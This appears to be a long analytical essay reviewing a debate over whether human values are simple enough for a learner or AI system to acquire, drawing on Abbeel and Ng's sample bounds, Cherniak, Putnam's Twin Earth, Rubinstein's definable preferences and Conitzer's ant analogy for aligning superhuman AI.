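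The post relies on a formula by the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. They studied a learner that watches an expert, such as a skilled driver, and tries to do as well by the expert's own standards. The learner doesn't know how much the expert cares about each of k features of a situation, such as speed or distance from other cars. It is enough for the learner to watch m demonstrations, where

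m = 2k ln(2k/d) / (e(1 − g))²

Here e is how far the learner may fall short, d is the chance that it falls short by more than that, and g is how much the expert cares about each step compared with the one before. The expert looks about 10 steps ahead when g is 0.9 and about 100 when g is 0.99. The post sets e at 0.1 and d at 0.05.

| How far ahead the expert looks | 10 features | 1,000 features |
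|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that "we are doomed" if it takes at least 20 billion samples to learn complex values. Reducing the features from 1,000 to 10 cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of about 180, and shortening the horizon from 100 steps to 10 cuts it by a factor of 100. The difficulty of learning values therefore depends on the length of the horizon as well as the number of features.

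The bigger problem is that the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, not the minimum needed (the post's footnote reads "it suffices"). A proof that 1,000 observations are enough to learn whether someone prefers tea to coffee wouldn't rule out learning it by asking her. The 21 billion figure therefore doesn't support the claim that complex values are impossible to learn.

Abbeel and Ng also assume that the learner can already recognise all the features. Learning how much a woman cares about fairness is relatively easy if the learner can already tell which outcomes she considers fair. The formula doesn't account for the extra learning needed if it must first find out what she counts as fair.

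A commenter on the post made a similar objection to evidence from language models. Researchers have found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can track the model's rating of how good or bad something is. The commenter pointed out that a model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but that nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number, because the number means something only to a mind that already has the concept. The post's author conceded that each dimension can have a long description, but said the length is "not arbitrarily high".

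Another commenter argued that a decent approximation of goodness can't take more than about 8 gigabytes, because some language models are that size and also encode much else. This upper limit is useful if those models do contain such an approximation, but we can infer little from it about how they would respond to situations unlike any in their training text.

The post proposes a test of whether values have about ten dimensions. If they do, predictions of a person's answers should stop improving much after she has compared about 150 pairs of options. But a positive result would show only that ten numbers are enough to predict her answers to questions that already use words such as "cruel" and "loyal".

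The claim about inconsistency is doubtful too. A man who judges flats only by their rent ignores nearly everything else about them, but his ranking is consistent. The man who preferred whichever flat was better on at least two of three criteria had circular preferences because of how he combined the criteria, not because he used only three.

### What consistency saves and what it costs

The limit on description length has some consequences for coherence. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank 10 options, so specifying one person's ranking takes about 22 bits. That ranking determines what the person would choose from any menu, meaning any selection of two or more of the options. If the person's choice from each menu were instead unrelated to the choices from the others, each of the 1,013 choices would have to be recorded separately, which would take about 2,290 bits in total.

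The gap grows quickly with the number of options. Storing a ranking of 50 options takes only about 214 bits, while storing an arbitrary choice from every possible menu of them takes about 650 terabytes, more than ten times Zheng and Meister's limit for the synapses. With 55 options, storing the arbitrary choices takes more than 8,000 terabytes, the highest capacity estimate. So nobody can have a settled but patternless choice for every menu that could be drawn from 55 films. A person could toss a coin each time, which would need no memory, but then the choices wouldn't be settled.

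Finite brains therefore need rules, but the rules don't have to be coherent. Joe's rule of taking whichever dessert is at the front of the counter is even simpler than a ranking, and it makes his choices inconsistent. A woman who always takes the second-cheapest bottle of wine can describe her rule in a few words, but adding a cheaper bottle to the list can change which of two bottles already on it she picks.

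In "Learnability and Rationality of Choice" (2003), the mathematician Gil Kalai connected consistent choice with how easily an observer can learn to predict it. If a person always takes her highest-ranked option, the number of examples the observer needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of options. If her choices could follow any pattern or none, that number grows exponentially, because the observer has to see what she chooses from nearly every possible set of options. This gives people a practical reason to be consistent, since friends and colleagues can then predict their choices. However, someone who always buys the second-cheapest wine is just as easy to predict, so the advantage comes from following a simple rule rather than from coherence itself.

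Consistent values may take little memory to store, but finding out whether one's values are consistent can take a lot of work. In the easy case of ranking films, a person could write down her preference for every pair of 100 films, then look for circular preferences by checking each of the 161,700 groups of three. At one group a second, this would take about 45 hours.

General principles are much harder to check for consistency. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined someone checking whether 138 of her beliefs can all be true together. The most direct method is to go through every combination of true and false for the basic statements that make up those beliefs. With 138 independent statements, there are 2^138 combinations, and Cherniak calculated that a computer couldn't check them all in 20 billion years, even if it checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton. People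 have far more than 138 beliefs, so he concluded that no finite mind could be required to keep all of them consistent.

Cherniak's example is about beliefs, but principles about what to do raise the same difficulty. A woman who believes in keeping promises, protecting her friends and treating strangers fairly can't check every possible situation to see whether these principles will ever conflict. His calculation somewhat overstates the difficulty, because there are often shortcuts. The woman may notice, for instance, that two principles concern entirely different matters. But nobody has found a shortcut that works quickly for every set of beliefs or principles, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

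Cherniak's argument therefore gives a reason to expect undetected conflicts in the values of anyone who picked them up piecemeal, from parents, friends, books and experience. It doesn't apply to someone who starts with one consistent ranking and derives every choice from it, because she has no need to check for conflicts. She could adopt such a ranking quickly by resolving to put money before everything else, but she would have to stop caring about her friends except when they were profitable.

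## Whether people can value what they cannot comprehend

A woman who puts money before everything else knows fairly well what she is after. Someone who cares about her friends may not, because nobody fully understands another person. Whether such cases count against the idea that cognition limits values depends on which of three claims is meant:

- **Finite description:** a person's values take no more information to describe than her brain and whatever shaped it.
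- **Representation:** people can value only what they can represent in some way, for instance by seeing it, imagining it or having a word for it.
- **Easy comprehension:** by default, people value only what they could fairly easily comprehend or influence.

Q Home argues that people can easily comprehend their own values. One reply calls this "trivially true" because cognition produces values, but that reason supports only the weaker claim that values can be described in finite terms. A woman's brain also produces her dreams and her accent, and she may be unable to comprehend or control either of them.

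Q Home also argued that people can't form preferences about things they can't consider. This supports the claim that people must be able to represent what they value, but a separate argument is needed to show that they must also comprehend it easily. Someone can consider a thing without comprehending it, as when she wonders what lies at the bottom of the ocean.

### From easy things to hard ones

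Q Home's argument for easy comprehension is about how people came to have their values.

1. If something was too hard for people to comprehend or influence in the past, it couldn't have been among their values.
2. People form new values out of old ones, by coming to care about things that resemble what they already care about.
3. So people today are unlikely to care about something that is hard to comprehend or influence, unless it is connected to something simpler.

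A thing can count as easy for people to change even if they don't know it exists. Cave dwellers had never heard of quantum waves, but they could easily change how many stone knives they had, and those knives were made of quantum waves.

Q Home thinks a few simple properties determine how easy something is to comprehend. For example, a green ball is easier to follow if it moves slowly and smoothly, doesn't jump from place to place, and has few parts. Something is easier to influence if simple actions change it. We could use such properties to sort everything that might matter to people into classes V1 to Vn, from easiest to hardest, without sudden jumps in difficulty. Q Home applies this to diamonds.

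| What someone might care about | How likely people are to care | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond, or the sight of one | Most likely | Easy to see and handle |
| Single atoms in the diamond | Less likely | Very small |
| Single particles of light bouncing off it | Less likely still | Very fast |
| Quantum entanglement between its atoms and other objects | Least likely | Follows a logic unlike that of everyday things |

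The order is plausible for most people, but some physicists devote their careers to entanglement. Q Home could reply that their interest grew out of ordinary curiosity, just as people care about subtle kinds of fairness because these resemble simpler ones. The second step allows for this. But if each new value only has to resemble an earlier one, a long enough series of resemblances could lead people to care about something very hard to understand. The argument is therefore better evidence about which values people start with than about which ones they can eventually acquire.

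There may also be no single order from easy to hard. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected that how simple a thing is depends on the concepts available for describing it. Steiner was worried about differences between people and AI systems, but people differ from one another too. A trained musician hears a change of key at once, while an untrained listener may notice only that the song sounds different. Q Home answered that there are several somewhat different scales and that any of them would do, because people and AI systems share them all. There may be shared scales for size and speed, but it is less clear that there is one for music.

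### Food and the machinery of taste

David Manheim objected to the first step, arguing that people can pursue something they don't comprehend. For thousands of years they picked the foods they liked, tried new ones and improved their cooking, although they knew nothing about the chemistry of food or how the brain produces taste.

Q Home replied that comprehending a thing means knowing how it behaves in normal circumstances, not why. By this definition, a caveman comprehends his spear without any theory of atoms. Q Home also distinguished three things a person might care about, of which only the second requires knowing any chemistry: having certain tastes, having particular chemicals cause those tastes, and keeping whatever connection now exists between chemicals and tastes.

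Manheim accepted that people can tell good food from bad once they have tried it. But he said that our judgements of the cases we can experience are weak evidence about the rest, and that our guesses get worse the further we go from what we know. A cook may know how much salt her soup needs without knowing whether she would like a cuisine she has never tasted. He also denied that people comprehend the brain processes behind such judgements just because they use them.

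Q Home thought this was a dispute about definitions. If someone has an oracle that solves certain problems, we can count it as part of her problem-solving ability even though she can't see how it works. Similarly, we can count the machinery that turns the sight of the Mona Lisa into the judgement "this is beautiful" as part of her ability to comprehend. Q Home added that Manheim had given no case in which people's values depend on how the machinery works. Wanting the most delicious food, for example, requires only that some foods are better than others.

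But if the machinery counts as comprehension, the claim loses most of its content. Suppose a man always picks the saltier of two dishes without noticing that salt attracts him. His tongue and brain respond to salt, so he would count as comprehending it. The same would be true of anything else that affects what people choose, so no pursued value could be a counterexample. The claim would then be that people pursue only what their brains can respond to, which is true but doesn't show that their values are simple.

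The claim is more substantive if comprehending a thing means being able to predict how it will behave. The cook comprehends her soup in this sense, but she may also want to eat the best meal anyone could make, and she can't predict what that would be. Q Home could say that she wants only the property of being delicious, which she knows well. But what would satisfy her depends on facts about her palate that she can't work out by thinking.

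Q Home admits that this machinery conflicts with the idea that a few simple properties measure how easy a thing is to comprehend, but argues that the conflict doesn't refute the idea. People remember their experiences poorly, enjoy very different ones, have no access to each other's, and can control them only in limited ways. Q Home concludes that an AI system shouldn't need to know what separates good films from bad ones to avoid killing people or tampering with their brains. It may well be right that we need to know little about people's values to leave them alone, but those values could still be very complicated.

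### Friends and random numbers

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who comments as TsviBT, objected that people value some things they never expect to comprehend fully. A friend is another mind that can always surprise us, and this is part of the point of friendship. People who seek fun or novelty likewise want something beyond what they already understand. He called such values provisional because nobody can finish spelling out what they are about.

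Q Home answered that people care about comprehensible properties of incomprehensible things, and compared a friend to a pseudorandom number generator, a program that uses a fixed rule to produce numbers that look random. A wish for the program to produce a particular number next, or to work in a particular way, might be too complicated for a person to understand. But a wish that nobody change its present rule, whatever it is, is easy to understand. Similarly, a woman might want her friend to go on being himself even though she couldn't fully describe him.

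This reply works well for novelty, because even very complicated things can have the simple property of being new to someone. It works less well for friendship, because friends want more than to preserve each other. Anyone can leave a program alone without knowing how it works, but a woman helping a friend through a divorce has to know something about him, and she may care about getting it right in ways she can't yet specify. Q Home could say that she cares about his happiness, which is a comprehensible property. But the word "happiness" covers details that depend on him, and she wants him to actually be happy, not just to match her present idea of happiness.

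### Wanting what a word refers to

A person's idea of a thing can be much poorer than the thing itself. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) argued that what a word refers to doesn't depend only on what is in the speaker's head.

Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks, tastes and quenches thirst like water but is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts and feelings when they said "water". Putnam held that the man on Earth was still talking about H2O, and his double about XYZ.

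On Putnam's account, someone can point to a glass and use "water" to mean whatever is the same liquid as what is in it. It may take centuries of research to find out what counts as the same liquid, but the word can refer to it in the meantime. This depends on the glass containing water, so the speaker will take back what she said if it turns out to contain gin.

People can also rely on one another. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell the two trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. He pointed out that most people who wear a gold wedding ring want it to be gold and not just look like gold, although few of them could test it.

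Putnam was writing about words, but according to the New Statesman (2025), he later concluded that the same must hold for thoughts, so that people on Earth think about water and people on Twin Earth think about twin water. If so, it should hold for wants too. A person in 1750 who knew no chemistry could want water itself, and a bride can want gold itself.

Not everyone accepts this account of meaning. Pietroski's *Semantic Internalism* contrasts it with the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that meanings are internal to the human minds that generate them. The philosopher John Searle argued that after discovering what water consists of, we could either reserve the word "water" for H2O or keep using it for anything with water's familiar properties.

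For values, we can partly avoid this dispute by asking what would disappoint someone. A thirsty traveller on Twin Earth who learns that he drank XYZ has no reason to complain, so he wanted only something that quenches thirst. A bride who learns that her ring is brass may be upset even if nobody could ever see the difference. She wanted gold, whatever the word "gold" means when used by someone who can't test for it.

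Valuing by reference means that a person can
 use a short thought to pick out something of unlimited complexity. Suppose a woman wants a national archive to survive exactly as it is. The archive might hold more information than any brain could, and she has read almost none of it. She can state her wish in one sentence, but specifying what would satisfy it without referring to the archive would take a description as long as the archive. The limit on description length applies to what is in her head, which includes the sentence but not the archive's contents.

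This fits the representation claim, because she does represent the archive, if only as "everything in that building". But it narrows the easy comprehension claim. Q Home can say that "unchanged" is a comprehensible property, but any object, however complicated, can have it. The claim then rules out little more than caring about obscure details for their own sake, such as wanting page 4,000 of the archive to contain a prime number of letters. Few people want things like that, so the claim is still true of most of us.

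Wants of this kind usually come with conditions the person does understand. If the woman learned that the archive contained nothing but random letters, she might stop caring about it, just as Putnam's speaker takes back her words about the gin. This counts in Q Home's favour. But the conditions only explain why she cares about the archive, and don't determine every detail of what she wants to keep.

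### What a limited language lets people prefer

In *Economics and Language*, the economist Ariel Rubinstein (2000) gives a reason to think people's minds restrict their preferences more than this. People often put their considerations into words before they choose, so the language they use limits which preferences they can have. "Get as many guns as possible, and only then worry about food" and "spend 35 per cent of my income on food and 65 per cent on guns" are both natural things to say. But no everyday rule corresponds to the utility function log(x + 1) × y, although mathematicians would find it simple.

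In *Definable preferences*, Rubinstein calls a preference definable if someone can state it in a given language. The language must contain a formula that is true of exactly those pairs of options in which the person prefers the first to the second.

In one example, a man compares cars on price, safety and a consumer rating. For each criterion, his language lets him say which of two cars is better, or that they are equal, and he can combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not". He can't name particular cars or say how much better one is. He could adopt the rule "prefer the car that is better on most criteria", but this rule can make his preferences circular, as it did for the man choosing a flat.

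Rubinstein shows that if the man's preferences are to be complete and transitive however the cars score, he must put the criteria in a fixed order and decide by the first one on which the cars differ. If price comes first, he prefers a car that is a dollar cheaper, however dangerous it is. He can't trade a little money for a lot of safety, because his language has no words for "a little" and "a lot". Economists usually leave such preferences out of their models, but Rubinstein thinks that from this point of view they may be the most natural ones.

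His other example is an employer who has a list of each candidate's past jobs but knows nothing about the firms. She can tell only whether two names on the lists are the same. Some of the rules she can state produce circular preferences. For instance, she might prefer one candidate to another if every firm he worked for after his first job had employed the other candidate earlier. If three candidates worked for A then B, B then C, and C then A, she would prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

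Rubinstein proves that if the preferences of the person hiring must be consistent, they can depend only on when each candidate stayed at a company and when he moved to another. She might prefer people who change jobs less often. But she has to be indifferent between someone who worked for Acme, Acme and Bolt and someone who worked for Crane, Crane and Dunn, because both stayed and then moved.

These limits are severe partly because Rubinstein doesn't allow names. For example, his language excludes the rule "prefer whoever spent longer with Alice". The employer could easily state this rule if she could refer to Alice, even if she knew nothing else about her. Putnam's speakers can refer to things this way, by using a name or pointing to a glass. So a language that describes things very poorly can still let people want complicated things, provided it lets them refer to those things.

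Rubinstein's premise also covers only choices that people put into words, so it applies better to the values people endorse than to the ones they pursue. Manheim's cook, for example, doesn't need a formula for good soup. The premise is strongest for families, firms and other groups, whose members have to state a rule to share it.

Ordinary language is also vaguer than Rubinstein's. Lipman (1999), in *Comments on Rubinstein's Economics and Language*, points out that nobody can say exactly where "tall" begins. If a ten-foot man is tall, and anyone a thousandth of an inch shorter than a tall person is also tall, then someone one inch high is tall. Lipman suggests that people's view of the world may itself be vague, rather than precise but vaguely expressed.

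Vagueness can be useful too. Lipman notes that contracts require people to take "appropriate care" because the parties can't foresee every situation and hope the meaning will be clear when one arises. A daughter who promises to look after her ageing father may value his care in the same way. Some details of what her promise requires may not exist until she has to decide them, whereas the details of the gold the bride wants already exist, even though the bride doesn't know them.

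### Whether learning and tools move the limit

What people can easily comprehend or influence changes with what they know and own. Steiner pointed out that pink paint seems simple only because factories already make it, and that someone starting with no technology would find it very hard to produce. If what people care about depends on what they can easily comprehend or influence, new technology should keep changing their values.

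Q Home replied that if technology had changed fundamental values, we would see life without it as lacking nearly everything that matters. Yet prehistoric people already had friendship, love and adventure. This is good evidence that old values persist when technology changes. It doesn't show that people never add new ones, such as a love of film or an interest in distant galaxies. Q Home would again have to derive these from something simpler.

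Education raises a similar difficulty. A child can't comprehend calculus, but many adults could after a year of lessons. If something that takes a year of lessons still counts as easy to comprehend, the limit is loose, and if ten years is allowed, it excludes almost nothing that any human has understood. If no lessons are allowed, the limit doesn't hold for people who love mathematics they had to be taught.

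There might still be a limit to what beings can learn. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers what would happen to beings who had reached their limit. He asks how people could direct AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. As an analogy, he imagines that ants can somehow direct humans, and that the humans do what the ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts.

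In one of his stories, the humans build bridges for the colonies and kill anteaters, but never study disease, so they can do nothing when the ants start dying. In another, they understand the fungus that is killing the ants but may act only in ways that ants would recognise, so they can steer an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

The ants could benefit from the antifungal without understanding it. If they could want their colony to survive by whatever means worked, as a patient wants whatever will cure her infection, the humans could use the drug on their behalf. The ants are doomed because the humans have to keep to actions the ants can understand.

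Letting the humans choose the means doesn't solve everything. Conitzer also imagines that the ant hill is sacred and nobody may alter it. To protect the ants, the humans fill Mars with laboratories and plan to move the Earth to safety as the sun changes. But they can't take the ants to other planets, because that would require a slightly different kind of hill. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might at some level have liked to go.

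In Conitzer's last story, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that the question is meaningful, because an ant that understood such things would no longer be much like an ant. He thinks that if the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would mostly be following its own view of what is good for them.

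People are better placed than ants because they can learn from one another and ask about things they don't yet understand. Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that language and culture will let people understand more and more. But he sees no reason to be confident that they could eventually understand everything important, and notes that after a century people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics.

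Q Home's limit applies only to the values people have now, but those values can include a wish for a more capable mind, as TristanTrim's do. Wanting to have certain preferences in future is different from having them now, though TristanTrim suggested the two may be the same. For example, a man who wants to love opera doesn't love it yet and may still find it boring.

People can value things they don't understand by referring to them. The short phrase "whatever I would want if I understood more" might pick out wishes that the person using it could never follow, so extrapolated values can go beyond what that person can now comprehend. Yudkowsky allowed for wishes so distant that people today would find them incomprehensible. The word "gold" also lets people refer to something they don't understand, but gold already exists, and a jeweller can test for it. If different ways of learning would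 lead a person to different wishes, the phrase may pick out no single set of wishes, and the person would have no expert like the jeweller to ask.

Even if the phrase picks out one set, he may not want to act on it. A patient who takes a drug she doesn't understand can tell whether she feels better, but he might see no good in what his wiser self chose. Yudkowsky's answer was to give such wishes more power to prevent things than to bring them about. The man could likewise let his wiser self forbid him to burn an archive he can't read, but not let it decide how he spends the rest of his life.
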